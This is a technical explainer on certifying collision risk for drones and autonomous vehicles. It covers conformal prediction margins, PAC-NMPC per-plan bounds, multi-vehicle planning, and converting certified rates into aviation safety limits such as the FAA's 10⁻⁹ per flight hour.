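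Suppose a drone overestimates its distance to a wall by 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15 and 31 centimetres in nine calibration examples. For 80% coverage, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the margin is the eighth-smallest error, 15 centimetres. For 90% coverage, k is 9 and the margin grows to 31 centimetres. For 95%, k would be 10, so nine examples are too few to set a margin. At least 19 examples are needed for 95% coverage and 999 for 99.9%.

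The 80% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. Feldman and colleagues point out that coverage varies from set to set around this average, with a known distribution. With nine examples, about 7% of calibration sets would give a margin that covers fewer than 60% of new errors.

A team that wants a separate confidence level has to choose a larger margin. With 200 examples, the conformal margin for 95% coverage is the tenth largest error, and its coverage is below 95% in about 45% of calibration sets. Applying the value-at-risk bound for fresh runs to the same errors gives the fifth largest as the margin, and its coverage is below 95% in at most 5% of sets. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction*, a 2026 paper that enlarges the detected outlines of obstacles by a conformal margin, also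 considers this stronger guarantee.

Conformal margins can also cover errors in a vehicle's estimate of its own position. To refuel in flight, an aircraft must steer a probe into a drogue, a basket that trails behind the tanker. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) calibrates the estimated displacement between the two and encloses the likely error in a box. The docking controller uses the box's dimensions as safety margins, along with separate allowances for position and control errors.

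### Why the margin changes the errors

A margin changes a robot's route, so the robot sees obstacles from different angles and distances, and the calibration examples may no longer represent its errors. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, solve this problem for robots that detect obstacles as three-dimensional boxes. In each calibration environment, they find the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes contain all the obstacles from every viewpoint in a large fixed sample. Conformal prediction turns these enlargements, one per environment, into a margin that holds for any route through the sampled viewpoints.

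The researchers tested the method in 100 new simulated rooms with chairs. For every permitted error rate they tried, the share of rooms in which the robot mistook part of an obstacle for free space stayed below the limit. When they instead used a conformal margin calibrated on average errors rather than errors from the worst viewpoint, the share exceeded the limit every time. They also tested the method on a four-legged robot in 30 arrangements of real chairs.

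Wide margins can block a route, so the robot combines its views as it moves. It treats a place as occupied only if the enlarged boxes from all its views so far include it. This is safe as long as the margin is sufficient from every viewpoint, because then no view can exclude a real obstacle.

Dixit and colleagues turn the perception guarantee into a collision guarantee by assuming that the robot knows its own state and that it never hits an obstacle that lies inside the box predicted for it. Strong gusts could break the second assumption for a drone, but a team could account for this by adding the two risks. If the margin is too small in at most 5% of environments, and at most 3% of all runs end in a collision despite a sufficient margin, the total collision probability is at most 8%. Simulated runs with random gusts, like those in the 2015 study, could provide the second bound.

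### A drone in a foggy cave

*SCORE* (Kim and Kim, 2026) applies conformal prediction to drones in caves and collapsed buildings, where there is little room for a margin. The drone estimates the distance from each point in space to the nearest surface. The planner avoids every point where the estimated distance is at most the drone's safety radius plus the conformal margin. The avoided region therefore follows the cave wall. Earlier methods enclose obstacles in simple shapes, such as boxes or convex hulls, which bulge into the passage wherever the wall curves.

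The comparison of the three shapes used 50 simulated flights per shape through a model of a real cave, ten at each of five fog levels, with visibility from 4 to 40 metres. The planner, start and goal were the same throughout, and the certified coverage was about 93% for every shape.

| Avoided region | Free area in the cave data | Flights that reached the goal safely | Flights with wall contact |
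|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the wall | 37.6 m² | 49 of 50 | 0 |
| Convex hull | 34.3 m² | 35 of 50 | 14 |
| Box | 27.9 m² | 27 of 50 | 2 |

Keeping a drone farther from obstacles is not always safer, and some of the failures occurred because the avoided region was too large. In ten flights, the hull or box narrowed the passage about 1.5 metres from the start. The planner repeatedly failed to find a way through and eventually produced trajectories that no drone could fly.

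The results also show that one can infer little about collisions from the coverage level, since all three shapes had nearly the same coverage. The cave study calibrates errors at small cells of space, and a drone passes through many cells in one run, so a 90% guarantee for each cell does not imply any definite guarantee for the whole run. Dixit and colleagues get a guarantee for whole runs because they use one worst-case number per environment.

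The flights themselves support a stronger statement. None of the 50 touched a wall, so if they were independent, the exact 95% upper bound on the probability of contact would be 5.8%. That bound would apply only to this cave, start and goal, and only if the five fog levels were equally common. The wider study also used synthetic laser and thermal sensors, and only the depth camera was a working part of the simulator.

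A single margin for all weather can also be too narrow in dense fog, where it covered only 76% of cases on real sensor data, against a target of 90%. Kim and Kim therefore widen the margin as visibility drops, judging visibility by how many laser pulses return to the sensor. This raised coverage in dense fog to 93%, but coverage was only about 83% in both light fog and rain. In rain, the single margin had covered almost 90%. An operator who flies mainly in the rain would need a separate calibration for rain.

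The guarantee covers only surfaces that the sensors can detect, because calibration cannot reveal an obstacle behind a corner. It also assumes that nothing in the cave moves. In the simulated flights, coverage ranged from 87% to 92%, so it sometimes fell slightly short of the target.

### Obstacles that move

A planner that must avoid people or other vehicles needs a margin around their predicted positions. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) treats their paths as random draws from an unknown distribution. A team records paths, compares a prediction model's forecasts with them, and uses the errors to calibrate the margin. The planner then avoids the whole region where each person or vehicle is likely to be.

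Longer forecasts need more data. Suppose the margins have to hold at all of the next 20 time steps with 95% probability. If the team divides the permitted 5% chance of failure equally, each step gets 0.25%, which requires at least 399 recorded paths. People may also step aside or stop when a drone approaches, and recordings made without the drone do not include such reactions.

Adaptive methods respond to this by changing the margin during the run, as one of the two planners in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) does. A drone can forecast a pedestrian's position, check the forecast a second later, and widen the margin if the forecast was wrong. Kim and Kim point out that a drone on a single flight through a cave gets no such feedback. Feldman and colleagues describe these methods' guarantees as somewhat weaker than those for whole runs.

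### Warning of failures that are hard to define

Some failures, such as flying uncomfortably close to a person, are easier to recognise than to define. Feldman and colleagues have someone watch runs of a policy and stop each one that becomes unsafe. The software stores the state in which each run was stopped, and in later runs it raises an alarm when the robot comes within a certain distance of a stored state. Conformal prediction sets that distance using the same stored failures, so none have to be set aside for calibration.

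On average, the alarm misses at most a chosen share ε of future failures. With 25 stored failures, the smallest ε the formula allows is 1/26, or about 3.8%. The guarantee covers only runs that fail, so it does not limit false alarms. If a policy fails in 15% of its runs and the alarm misses 10% of those failures, 1.5% of all runs fail without a warning.

The researchers also used the alarm to switch a quadrotor to a backup mode that steers it towards states from earlier safe runs. They tested this in 30 real flights across six navigation tasks and report that it made the controller safer. But the guaranteed miss rate applies only to the original policy. The backup mode changes how the quadrotor flies and may introduce new kinds of failure, so certifying the combined controller requires new runs.

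## Recomputing the bound during flight

A vehicle that replans its path as it moves gets a new policy several times a second, so a certificate from before take-off doesn't cover the new policies. Polevoy and colleagues built PAC-NMPC to compute a new bound for every plan. In nonlinear model predictive control (NMPC), a computer uses a model of the vehicle to plan about a second ahead, the vehicle carries out part of the plan, and the computer plans again from the state the vehicle has reached.

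### One planning interval

For a car, a plan consists of an acceleration and a steering rate for each of 12 time steps of 0.1 seconds, so 24 numbers describe 1.2 seconds of driving. These numbers replace the gains of Kobilarov's point robot, and the policy distribution is a Gaussian over them with a separate variance for each.

Every 0.2 seconds, the software goes through these steps:

1. It reads the vehicle's current state and takes the previous policy distribution, shifted forward by 0.2 seconds, as its starting point.
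2. It draws 1,024 control sequences from the distribution.
3. It simulates each sequence without noise to get an intended path, and calculates feedback gains that pull the vehicle back towards that path.
4. It simulates each sequence again, this time with random disturbances and feedback, and records the cost and any constraint violation.
5. It searches for the means and variances that minimise J⁺ + γC⁺. Here J⁺ is Kobilarov's bound on the expected cost, C⁺ is his bound on the probability of a constraint violation, and γ is a weight, which the researchers set to 10.
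6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until time runs out, then sends the mean control sequence and its feedback gains to the vehicle.

The command at time step t is

u_t = u_t* + K_t(x_t* − x_t),

where u_t* is the planned command, x_t* the intended state, x_t the actual state and K_t the feedback gains. A standard formula, the linear quadratic regulator, computes the gains from the intended path, so they add no parameters to the policy distribution. This matters for the bound because the Rényi divergence adds up over all parameters.

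A graphics processor simulates the trajectories in parallel. In the simulated driving tests, one round of steps 2 to 5 took about 3.7 milliseconds. The software completed an average of 54 rounds per interval, simulating more than 55,000 trajectories.

The vehicle keeps moving while the computer plans, so the first 0.2 seconds of a new plan contain commands the vehicle is already carrying out. The search leaves these commands unchanged. The vehicle then follows the next 0.2 seconds of the plan, and a newer plan replaces the remaining 0.8 seconds.

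### Checking the bounds against the model

The first driving test used a simulated car on a looping route beside round obstacles. At each planning interval, Polevoy and colleagues compared the bound on the collision probability with a *Monte Carlo estimate*, the share of many simulated trajectories of the same plan that ended in a collision. The estimate exceeded the bound in 1 of 482 intervals, fewer than the about 24 allowed at 95% confidence.

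They then left the random disturbances out of the optimisation but kept them in the check. The bound held in 93.9% of intervals with feedback and in 64.7% without it. The first figure is high for a controller that ignores the disturbances when planning. With this number of trajectories, the bound cannot go below 3.4%, so it holds whenever the true risk is lower than that, however wrong the model is. The check is only demanding when the car is close to an obstacle.

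The researchers then tested two physical vehicles in a room with a motion-capture system. One was a tenth-scale rally car that carried its own computer and avoided virtual obstacles. The other was an aeroplane with a 24-inch (61-centimetre) wingspan, controlled by a desktop computer. It flew five loops of a square route past obstacles. The aeroplane's model has 17 state variables and takes longer to simulate, so each bound used fewer trajectories.

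| Vehicle | Trajectories per bound | Smallest possible bound | Reported bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 5,120 | 3.4% | at most 5% |
| Rally car | 2,048 | 5.4% | at most 10% |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 1,024 | 7.6% | about 10% |

The third column follows from Kobilarov's formula at 95% confidence. Most of the aircraft's reported 10% bound therefore comes from the small number of trajectories. The smallest possible bound more than doubles from the first row to the last, so the rise in the reported bounds is only weak evidence of which vehicle is more likely to crash.

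The formula also limits how much the plan can change. A 5% bound for the simulated car requires the average of exp(D₂) over the earlier distributions to be at most 2.1. If the search shifts the means of all 20 adjustable parameters equally, each mean can move by only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The bounds for both physical vehicles also held against the Monte Carlo estimates. But those estimates came from the simulated model, whose noise the researchers had fitted to 2,500 data points for the car and 2,000 for the aircraft. The comparison shows that the bound is correct for the model, but not that either vehicle crashes as rarely as the model predicts. If the aircraft's five loops were independent and free of collisions, they would show with 95% confidence only that it collides in at most 45% of loops.

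The rally car did provide some evidence from actual collisions. When the optimisation included noise but no feedback, the car hit virtual obstacles twice, probably because of motion that the noise model did not capture. Without noise in the optimisation, it hit obstacles both with and without feedback. With the full method, the car avoided them.

### From one interval to a whole flight

Each planning interval has its own bound, so a bound of 5% is useful only over a short time. The sum of the bounds reaches 100% after 20 intervals, or 4 seconds. For the aircraft, with a bound of about 10%, it takes 2 seconds.

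Adding the collision probabilities is slightly too pessimistic. Each bound starts from the state the vehicle has actually reached, so if all the bounds are true, one can multiply the chances of getting through each interval. Twenty intervals at 95% each guarantee about a 36% chance of no collision, but after 20 seconds the guaranteed chance is less than 1%.

The vehicles evidently did much better than this. A car with a real collision probability of 5% per interval would collide about 24 times in 482 intervals on average, but the simulated car avoided the obstacles. Much of the difference arises because the bound cannot fall below a minimum value. Each bound also covers the whole 1.2-second plan, and the vehicle usually replaces the risky end of a plan before reaching it.

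The bounds' permitted error probabilities also add up, as they do over rounds of training. Dividing the 5% equally among 20 bounds is easy and raises the smallest possible bound for the simulated car only from 3.4% to 4.8%, but reducing the collision bounds themselves is much harder.

Suppose a one-minute flight is divided into 300 intervals, and the bounds for all the intervals must add up to at most 5% and hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. Each bound then has to be about 0.017%. To reach that, Kobilarov's formula needs more than 600 million trajectories per interval, even if the plan has stopped changing and no trajectory collides. The exact binomial bound needs about 52,000 fresh trajectories of the final plan, none of which collide. The simulated car's processor already generates about 52,000 trajectories per interval, but it uses them to find the plan.

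### Where the controller departs from the proof

Kobilarov's proof does not strictly cover the bounds that PAC-NMPC reports, partly because PAC-NMPC normalises its importance weights. Normalising can, however, prevent a dangerous error. In the earlier example, where all 200 old runs collided but hardly any used gains like the new ones, the plain weighted average was around 0.1%, but with normalised weights it would be 100%. Normalising may therefore often make the estimate more cautious, but nobody has proved that the resulting bound has 95% confidence.

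The search for the best plan also minimises the bound directly, using the same trajectories as the bound. The resulting error is probably small for the car. If random disturbances alone caused collisions in 3% of trajectories, a search over 20 numbers with 5,120 trajectories could make the estimate about one percentage point too low, and the bound's margin is at least 3.4 points.

The vehicle also departs from the theorem in a more basic way, because it follows the mean control sequence, while the bound applies to a sequence drawn at random. Suppose a car's random plans pass a pillar at sideways distances from the pillar's centre with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre. The car collides if it passes within 10 centimetres of the centre. Only 8% of the random plans result in a collision, but the mean plan leads straight into the pillar. The search would normally move the distribution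 to one side, but the theorem does not rule out this case.

The simulated car's software plans 10 commands per second and interpolates them to 50 per second for execution. Polevoy and colleagues assume that the bounds still hold.

Testing the final plan on new simulations would remove most of these problems. The software could freeze the mean sequence and its feedback gains, simulate 1,024 new trajectories with commands at the executed rate, and apply the exact binomial bound. If none of them collided, the bound would be 0.3% at 95% confidence, compared with at least 7.6% from Kobilarov's formula. A full round of optimisation on the aircraft's computer took about 8.5 of the 200 milliseconds available, so there should be time for one extra batch of simulations.

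Polevoy and colleagues base their case for the method on tests. Besides checking the bounds, they planned a two-second drive past two obstacles and compared minimising the bound with two alternatives: minimising an ordinary estimate of cost and collisions plus a penalty for changing the distribution, and RA-MPPI, a sampling-based planner that takes account of risk. Minimising the bound gave the lowest expected cost and collision probability. A reviewer had asked Kobilarov for a similar comparison in 2015. Polevoy and colleagues' comparison covers only one planning problem, but it suggests that the bound is a good quantity to minimise even where the proof does not apply.

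### Seeing past the end of the plan

A controller that plans only 1.2 seconds ahead can drive into a dead end and stay there, because turning back scores worse than staying put unless the plan is long enough to reach the way out. In *Robust Perception-Based Navigation using PAC-NMPC with a Learned Value Function*, Polevoy, Gonzales and colleagues (2025) address this by using reinforcement learning in simulation to train a policy together with a *value function*, which estimates the cost of getting from a given position to the goal. PAC-NMPC then adds the value function's estimate at the end of each plan to the cost of the plan itself.

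The value function takes the car's state and the distances measured by a laser scanner in 64 directions. To evaluate the end of a plan, the software predicts the scanner's measurements there by recalculating the distances to the obstacle points currently in view. An additional constraint requires the estimated cost to the goal to be lower at the end of each plan than at the start.

A learned value function can be wrong, so the software estimates its uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's neurons each time the network evaluates a simulated trajectory. If the resulting values vary widely, the bound on expected cost increases. Dropout takes no extra time because PAC-NMPC already has to evaluate the network once per trajectory.

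The researchers tested five controllers in simulation, each in 100 cluttered environments and 100 environments full of U-shaped traps. A violation meant breaking a speed limit or coming within half a metre of an obstacle.

| Controller | Reached goal, clutter | Violations, clutter | Reached goal, traps | Violations, traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-NMPC with value function | 97% | 0% | 93% | 0% |
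| PAC-NMPC with distance to goal | 76% | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| PAC-NMPC with map and route planner | 89% | 7% | 91% | 5% |
| Learned policy alone | 90% | 7% | 82% | 16% |
| MPPI with value function | 70% | 23% | 55% | 36% |

The route planner sometimes sent the car through hidden obstacles, which the scanner detected too late. MPPI, a sampling-based planner that does not minimise a bound, had the most violations even though it used the same learned value function. It also lacks PAC-NMPC's feedback, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the bound.

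With no violations in 100 environments, the 95% confidence upper bound on the violation rate for a whole drive in that kind of environment is 3.0%. The bounds for individual plans were below 5% on average, but their sum would be too large to be useful after a few seconds of driving. Counting complete drives therefore gives a much tighter bound for a whole drive here than adding up the plan bounds.

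Again the researchers compared the bounds with Monte Carlo estimates. When the optimisation included dropout, the estimated probability of a violation exceeded its bound in 0.34% of planning intervals, and the estimated cost never exceeded its bound. Without dropout, the estimates exceeded the violation bound in 1.45% of intervals and the cost bound in 65.49%. Ignoring the network's uncertainty made the cost bound unreliable but had little effect on the violation bound. In this version, a violation could be unsafe motion or a plan that made no progress, so the bound does not cover collisions alone.

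The researchers tested PAC-NMPC on a physical rally car, using the value function from simulation, in 20 random arrangements of up to eight barrels in a space of 8 by 6 metres. The car reached the goal in 95% of them, got stuck in 5% and never hit a barrel, while the learned policy alone had violations in 15%. The researchers repeated the test with models trained for a car with the wrong distance between its axles, 0.5 metres instead of 0.33. PAC-NMPC still had no collisions but got stuck in 20% of the environments, and the learned policy had violations in 30%.

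This test shows how PAC-NMPC limits the effect of a bad learned component. The value function affects where the car heads, but the obstacle constraint is computed from scanner data and simulated motion. A poor value function may therefore leave the car stuck without making a crash more likely. This protection depends on the motion model, which still had the correct axle distance in this test. Twenty drives without a collision give a 95% confidence upper bound of 14% on the collision rate.

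The researchers also simulated an aeroplane with the scanner. Surprisingly, a value function trained for a car worked better than one trained for the aeroplane. The researchers suggest the car's value function may be easier to learn because it has fewer state variables. The results for the aeroplane do not count violations of its speed limit. The method also assumes accurate predictions of the scanner's future measurements, and dropout does not capture the scanner's noise.

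### A fixed-wing aircraft with a depth camera

In 2026, Polevoy and colleagues reported flights of a small aeroplane that detects obstacles with an onboard depth camera. The aircraft has a wingspan of 32 inches (81 centimetres) and may fly at up to 7 metres per second. It cannot reliably stop and turn around inside a trap, so it must avoid entering one.

The controller plans 1.1 seconds ahead and replans every 0.1 seconds. Each bound uses 1,024 trajectories and holds with 95% confidence. The aircraft must stay between 1.25 and 3.25 metres above the floor and at least 0.6 metres from every obstacle point the camera has detected. Because the camera has a limited field of view, the software also checks up to ten earlier images.

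At full speed the aircraft covers 0.7 metres between time steps, but the 0.6-metre distance allows for this. If two successive positions on a straight path are both at least 0.6 metres from an obstacle point, the path between them stays at least 0.49 metres away, which is more than half the wingspan (0.41 metres).

Three changes make the guarantee match the actual flight more closely. The optimisation now limits the violation bound to 10%, whereas earlier versions only weighed the bound against the cost. A separate bound covers progress towards the goal, so the violation bound refers only to unsafe motion. The software can also finish with the low-variance round described earlier, so that the bound better fits the mean plan.

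With 1,024 trajectories, the bound is at least 7.6%, so the 10% limit leaves only about 2.4 percentage points for the estimated violation rate. Even if the distribution has stopped changing, the software can accept a plan only if no more than about 24 of the trajectories violate a constraint. With 24 violations in 1,024 fresh trajectories, the exact binomial bound would be about 3.3%.

The search starts from the learned policy's proposed plan, or from the previous plan if the proposal would break a constraint. To extend the proposal beyond the next step, a neural network predicts what the camera will see along the path. The aircraft succeeded in 90% of 100 simulated rooms with traps. The success rate was 3% without the learned starting point and 11% with a simple geometric prediction of the camera image instead of the neural network. Finding a good plan thus depends heavily on the learned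 parts, even though the violation bound does not assume that they are correct.

| Controller | Simulated rooms | Rooms with an added horizontal bar | Physical rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-NMPC with learned guidance | 90% | 76% | 80% |
| PAC-NMPC with map and route planner | 85% | 76% | 40% |
| Learned policy alone | 81% | 46% | 40% |

Each simulated result comes from 100 rooms. The difference between 90% and 85% could easily be due to chance, but the learned policy's drop from 81% to 46% is clear. That policy had trained only on vertical cylinders, and one horizontal bar made it fail more than half the time. PAC-NMPC could still check its plans against the bar because the obstacle constraint does not depend on an obstacle's shape.

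The physical tests used ten room layouts built from play tunnels and pipes, along with the building's steel beams and a spiral staircase. PAC-NMPC with learned guidance succeeded in eight layouts, and the other two controllers succeeded in four each. If the controllers were equally good, a difference at least this large favouring the new one would occur about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Two failures in ten flights give a 95% upper bound of 51% on the failure rate.

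The 10% limit applies to each plan, and a flight consists of many plans, so these failures are consistent with the limit. At ten plans per second, bounds of 10% add up to 100% in one second. Polevoy and colleagues state that their guarantees cover a limited time and do not establish safety for the whole flight.

The guarantees also depend on what the camera detects. In one flight, noise in the depth image made the violation bound rise suddenly. A false obstacle like this makes the controller more cautious, but if the camera misses a real obstacle, the bound stays low while the aircraft flies towards it. The software reduces each image to 16 by 12 pixels, so at 5 metres one pixel covers about 0.6 metres. The researchers acknowledge that this may hide thin obstacles. The resolution was enough for the obstacles they used, which were 0.4 to 0.8 metres wide, but a wire or a thin branch could disappear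 from the image.

The aircraft also relied on external equipment. A motion-capture system measured its position and velocity 180 times a second, and a laptop received its camera images over Wi-Fi and calculated the commands. The bound does not include errors from navigating without motion capture, such as drift in the aircraft's estimate of its position. The researchers modelled motion errors with a Gaussian fitted to flight data, and an unusual gust could cause errors that this model does not capture.

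They also give a theoretical reason for combining a learned policy with constraints. They prove that if training penalises violations strongly enough and a safe policy exists, some safe commands close to the learned optimum still make progress towards the goal. The proof assumes a perfect value function, whereas a learned one estimates progress with an unknown error.

### Several vehicles at once

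When vehicles share a space, the risk to each depends on what the others do next. In *Multi-Agent Feedback Motion Planning using Probably Approximately Correct Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Gonzales, Polevoy and colleagues, 2025), each vehicle sends its state and current policy distribution to the others at the start of every planning interval. It then samples the others' possible paths from their distributions and optimises its own plan against them.

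The calculation treats the other vehicles' policies as fixed during the interval, although they are all changing at the same time. The bound therefore describes a situation that no longer exists when the plans are ready. Two cars approaching each other could each find a plan that is safe under this assumption, yet both swerve into the same gap. The researchers reduce this risk with a cost term that gives all vehicles a consistent rule for which way to turn. In a test where three cars had to cross the centre of a circle, the cars blocked each other in 20% of trials without the rule and in none with it.

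Even if each vehicle's bound is correct, the bounds must be added to cover the whole team. If three cars each have a collision bound of 5%, their combined bound is 15% for one interval.

In the main simulation, three cars drove in a wedge formation through 50 random obstacle fields. The researchers then added errors of about 0.9 metres to the positions the cars shared.

| Controller | Position errors | Collisions |
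|---|---|---|
| PAC-NMPC | None | 0 |
| RA-MPPI | None | 38 |
| PAC-NMPC, ignoring the errors | About 0.9 m | 26 |
| PAC-NMPC, sampling the errors | About 0.9 m | 2 |
| RA-MPPI, sampling the errors | About 0.9 m | 33 |

To account for position errors, each car samples possible true positions for the others at the start of every simulated trajectory. A car that ignored these errors often swerved to avoid a teammate that was not there and hit a fixed obstacle. It also exceeded its bound on expected cost in about 10% of plans, twice the 5% that 95% confidence allows. When it sampled the errors, it exceeded the bound in about 2% of plans.

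Gonzales and colleagues also report average probabilities of constraint violation, as low as 0.5% for the leading car without position errors. These must be estimates rather than certified bounds, because getting a bound of 0.5% from Kobilarov's formula at 95% confidence would take about 277,000 trajectories, and each round of optimisation used 1,024.

The software performed 200 rounds of optimisation per plan, while the single-car simulation completed 54 in its 0.2-second interval. Real-time use would probably require faster computers or fewer rounds. The researchers also simulated two fixed-wing aircraft flying the same rectangular route in opposite directions. The aircraft stayed at least the required distance apart for two full loops, which is too few to estimate a collision rate.

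## Comparing a certified collision rate with aviation requirements

An engineer has to convert a collision probability of 1% per run to the same unit of time and the same type of event before comparing it with an aviation safety limit. Aviation authorities set limits on equipment failures, deaths on the ground and mid-air collisions, most of them per flight hour.

### What the limits count

The best-known limit for airliners and other large transport aircraft appears in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on aircraft systems from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Each catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour or less. The FAA calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)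 uses matching categories.

The 10⁻⁹ figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British authorities put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from aircraft systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They then assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

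The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to each failure condition, and an aircraft may have many. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours. A condition at this limit would have about a 6% chance of occurring in the fleet, but 100 such conditions would cause six catastrophes on average. The FAA states that its probability values are not goals for the accident rate.

The FAA also applies its numerical probability requirements only to hazards that can be controlled statistically, such as the failure of parts that break at a known rate. A learned policy that steers into a wall while every part works has a design error, which the FAA wants manufacturers to prevent through a disciplined development process. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

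Drones have different limits. The *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, sorts drone operations into six levels, SAIL I to VI, with higher levels requiring more evidence. The European version is part of EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). Its targets protect people who have no part in the operation, and each SAIL corresponds to a maximum rate at which the operator may lose control of the drone.

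| Rules | Event | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Transport aircraft | Each catastrophic failure condition | about 10⁻⁹ |
| Transport aircraft | Each hazardous failure condition | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Transport aircraft | Each major failure condition | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Drones under SORA | Death of an uninvolved person on the ground | 10⁻⁶ |
| Drones under SORA | Mid-air collision, mainly uncontrolled airspace | 10⁻⁷ |
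| Drones under SORA | Mid-air collision, mainly controlled airspace | 10⁻⁹ |
| Drones at SAIL VI | Each catastrophic failure condition | 10⁻⁸ |

The last row comes from EASA's guidance for high-risk drones. Several commenters objected during the consultation that such thresholds were arbitrary and stricter than those for crewed aircraft. EASA replied that the thresholds follow from SORA's targets.

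A drone that hits a tree in an empty field would count as a collision in every certificate discussed so far, but it does not count towards any of the SORA targets. For flights over people, the FAA's rules for small drones (Part 107) limit the harm from one impact rather than the rate of impacts. In one category, for example, the drone must not injure a person more severely than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) of energy would.

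### From a rate per run to a rate per hour

If a run lasts t hours and fails with probability q, and the risk is the same at every moment, the failure rate per hour is

λ = −ln(1 − q) / t,

which is close to q/t when q is small. A team that flies 299 five-minute runs without a collision can certify a collision probability of 1% per run, or 0.12 per hour. Short runs give much higher rates. The certificate for Majumdar and colleagues' small drone allowed failures in up to 11.4% of five-second flights, which is 87 per hour, or one every 41 seconds. PAC-NMPC's limit of 10% for each 1.1-second plan converts to about 345 per hour if the aircraft flies each plan to its end.

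These figures assume that the drone spends the whole hour among obstacles as dense as those in the test. If it spends only 1% of its flying time among such obstacles and is safe otherwise, 87 per hour becomes 0.87. The operator has to measure that fraction in actual use, because it is part of the operating distribution.

Averaging over a long flight can also hide a risk concentrated in one phase. For failures confined to one phase of flight, the FAA applies the limit to each flight and does not allow averaging over flight hours. Suppose a landing function fails catastrophically once in 100 million flights, and each flight lasts ten hours. The hourly average of 10⁻⁹ appears to meet the limit, but the failure rate per flight is 10⁻⁸, which is ten times the limit.

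For SORA's ground target, the team also has to convert crashes into deaths. Suppose a falling drone kills anyone within an area of 5 square metres, and 100 people per square kilometre are outdoors below it. A crash then kills 0.0005 people on average, so a target of 10⁻⁶ deaths per flight hour allows one crash in 500 flight hours. Over a district with 10,000 people per square kilometre outdoors, the same target allows one crash in 50,000 flight hours.

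### Three billion hours

If the failure rate is constant, the number of failure-free hours needed for a 95% certificate is about 3 divided by the limit, as with failure-free runs.

| Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 aircraft flying without pause |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340 years |

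One failure during testing raises the last figure to about 540 years. The FAA treats a calculated probability of up to three times 10⁻⁹ as close enough, but demonstrating even that probability through flight testing alone would take 114 years.

The amount of testing is manageable for a drone over sparsely populated land. Certifying a rate of at most one crash in 500 hours takes 1,500 crash-free hours, which ten drones flying eight hours a day complete in 19 days. Regulators already accept evidence of this kind. The FAA's airworthiness criteria for the Matternet M2, a delivery drone it certified in 2022, required flight tests without any failure that led to a loss of flight, control or containment, or to an emergency landing outside the recovery area. According to slides by EASA (2023), version 2.5 of SORA added an approach based on functional tests.

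### The argument against testing alone

Two papers from 1993 made the standard case that testing cannot demonstrate extremely low failure rates for software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* first considers the test times, then whether running several independently written versions of a program and letting them vote would solve the problem. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. But showing that the failures are this independent requires observing how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the combined system.

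Knight and Leveson had already found evidence against independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because some cases are hard for every programmer.

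Littlewood and Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that, for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without one. Its chance of running for another 10t hours without a failure is 9%. They also examined other evidence, such as mathematical proofs and the quality of the development process, and concluded that none of it justified claiming a failure rate near 10⁻⁹ per hour.

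A safety argument can also use engineers' confidence in the software before testing. *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) analyses software that may contain no faults. Suppose reviewers are 90% sure before testing that a program has none. After it runs for t hours without failure, the chance that it will survive ten times as long is at least 93%, even under the most pessimistic assumption about how often faulty software fails. The argument depends on the evidence for the 90% figure, which may be reasonable for a short program with a proof. It does not apply to a policy that is known to collide in some of its runs, because the probability that such a policy is free of faults is zero.

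Aircraft manufacturers instead avoid testing for the whole system's failure rate. They measure the failure rates of parts, calculate the system's rate from those, and design the system so that several parts must fail together before anyone is hurt. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical for complex systems, and it lets manufacturers rely on controlled development methods to find errors in requirements, design and software. Nobody derives a failure rate for the software, so the point of the 1993 papers stands. Airliners have nevertheless been very safe, and the FAA cites service experience as its reason for leaving the values unchanged since Concorde. That experience comes from conventional software, in which engineers can trace each line to a written requirement.

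### Simulating a rare failure in stages

A simulator can reach much lower rates than flight tests if it concentrates on the runs that come close to failure. One such method is *multilevel splitting*. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, L₁ to L_m, where the last is the failure itself and each can happen only after the one before:

q = P(L₁) · P(L₂ | L₁) · … · P(L_m | L_(m−1)).

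For a drone, the levels could be distances to the nearest obstacle of 5, 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 metres. Suppose a tenth of simulated flights come within 5 metres, a tenth of those come within 3 metres, and so on. Multiplying the six probabilities of 0.1 gives a collision probability of 10⁻⁶ per flight.

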